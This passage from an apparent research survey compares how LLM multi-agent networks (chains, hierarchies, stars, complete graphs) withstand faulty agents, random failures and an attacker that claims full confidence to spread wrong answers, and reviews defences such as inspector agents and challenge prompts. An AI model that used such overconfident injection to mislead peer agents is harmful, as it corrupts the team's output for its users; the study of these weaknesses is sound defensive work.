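Huang and colleagues attribute the result to whether later agents can compare answers. In a hierarchical team, a senior agent sees several answers to the same task, so it has a chance to reject a bad one. In a chain, each agent receives only the previous agent's work and has no alternative to compare it with. The three shapes ranked in the same order for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of introducing errors. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical drops as 12.1% and 9.2% without explaining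 the difference.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, since the systems also differ in size, roles and instructions. One chain system and one flat system handled only programming, the task on which errors did the most damage, while both hierarchical systems handled all four tasks. Depending on how the averages were calculated, this may have made the hierarchy look better.

The position of the faulty agent also matters. In the main tests, the faulty agent was always a working member, such as a coder or debater, so the agent that gave the final result was reliable. This makes a hierarchy resemble a network with a trusted agent, which works as long as nobody compromises that agent. Performance fell further when Huang and colleagues instead introduced faults into the agents that assign tasks. In MetaGPT, programming accuracy fell to 22.0% with a faulty product manager, compared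 with 26.8% with a faulty coder.

Changing the agents' instructions recovered most of the performance that a chain lost to a faulty agent, without changing the chain's links. Self-collaboration solved 76.2% of the programming problems with no faulty agent, and 43.3% when one agent's instructions had been rewritten to make it faulty. Telling every agent to challenge the messages it received raised this to 70.7%, recovering 83% of the loss. Adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages brought the figure to 75.0%, a recovery of 96.4%. Much of the chain's weakness therefore came from agents accepting messages without challenging them.

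### When agents fail at random

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied accidental failures instead of attacks. In each round, every agent has the same probability p of giving a random answer, independently of the others. If A(p) is the team's accuracy at that failure rate, its resilience is

R = (1/A(0)) · ∫₀¹ A(p) dp

Resilience, R, is the team's average accuracy over all failure rates p, divided by its accuracy without failures. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% at p = 0 to zero at p = 1, R is 0.5. If it stays near 80% until half the answers are random and then drops, R is higher. A poor team can also have a high R, because a team that always guesses never gets worse and so has a resilience of 1.

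Zhou and colleagues tested 30 random networks on questions about legal chess moves and found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. They also found that a team with a hierarchical network was more resilient than one built around a central agent, even though both had the same prompts and the same number of agents and links. Rewriting the prompts also improved resilience considerably.

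These findings fit the idea that links provide backup, but they apply only to random failures. Random wrong answers usually differ from one another, so correct answers stand out, but attackers can all keep sending the same wrong answer. The final answer also combines all the agents' replies, so voting could make a larger team more resilient even if its members never exchanged messages.

To find better networks for a fixed number of agents and links, Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a team would answer a question correctly. The predictor was right 86% of the time on unseen examples. They then trained a language model to propose networks that the predictor rated highly, and adjusted each agent's prompt to suit its position. They report that, on tests of reasoning, mathematics and chess, the resulting teams were more resilient than those from earlier design methods.

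### How far a good answer travels

Zheng and colleagues claim that CP-WBFT tolerates six faulty agents out of seven (85.7%), which would be far beyond the one-third limit. But the six were weaker models that followed the method and did not lie about their confidence. In the theory's terms, all seven agents were normal, so the experiment doesn't test the limit.

The "faulty" agents were also often right. In the version with stated confidence, 70% of the initial answers to school mathematics questions on the complete network were correct. Even if the strong agent made no mistakes, the six "faulty" agents must have been right about 65% of the time.

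Zheng and colleagues gave the version with the probe a harder start, choosing ten questions per task that only the one strong agent initially answered correctly. By the end, the method had selected the right answer every time, on every network. Ten questions is a small sample, though. A method that works 74% of the time would still get all ten right about once in twenty attempts.

The share of individual agents that ended with the correct answer depended on the network. It was the same for mathematics and for safety questions, which tested whether agents could tell harmless requests from harmful ones:

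| Network of seven | Agents correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Complete | 7 |
| Star, strong agent at the centre | 7 |
| Random, layered or tree | 4 |
| Chain | 3 |
| Star, strong agent at the edge | 2 |

Agents adopt a more confident neighbour's answer only once, so the correct answer spreads only to the strong agent's direct neighbours. In the table, the correct agents are therefore the strong agent and those neighbours. At the edge of a star, the strong agent has one neighbour, so two agents end up correct. In the middle of a chain it has two, so three do. With more rounds of adoption, the correct answer would have reached every agent on all these networks.

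The best-informed agent's position in the network explains the pattern, and robustness does not. Both star networks are only 1-robust, yet one did as well as the complete network and the other did worst.

The same links can also spread a wrong answer given with high confidence. When Lee and colleagues gave CP-WBFT an attacker that claimed a confidence of 1 on the AIME problems, every agent on the complete network ended up wrong on every problem. On the network with three fewer links, the average accuracy of all seven agents was 21%, about what we would expect if two of the agents had no link to the attacker and kept their usual accuracy. Here, the missing links protected agents from the wrong answer, but they would also have kept out a correct one.

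SAC reduces the spread of errors but doesn't stop it. On the same AIME problems, in the network with three fewer links, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 63% to 78%, while the strong agents' accuracy fell from 78% to 68%. More links help when agents adopt correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues try to encourage this by including examples in their prompts of neighbours correcting an agent's mistake and of neighbours talking an agent out of a correct answer.

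An error can lead to a correction if another agent notices it. Huang and colleagues describe two agents writing a program that already contained a mistake when the researchers inserted another. The second agent noticed the inserted mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent then fixed both. Subtle errors are less likely to trigger such a review. The teams generally coped better with code that broke the programming language's rules than with code that ran but did the wrong thing.
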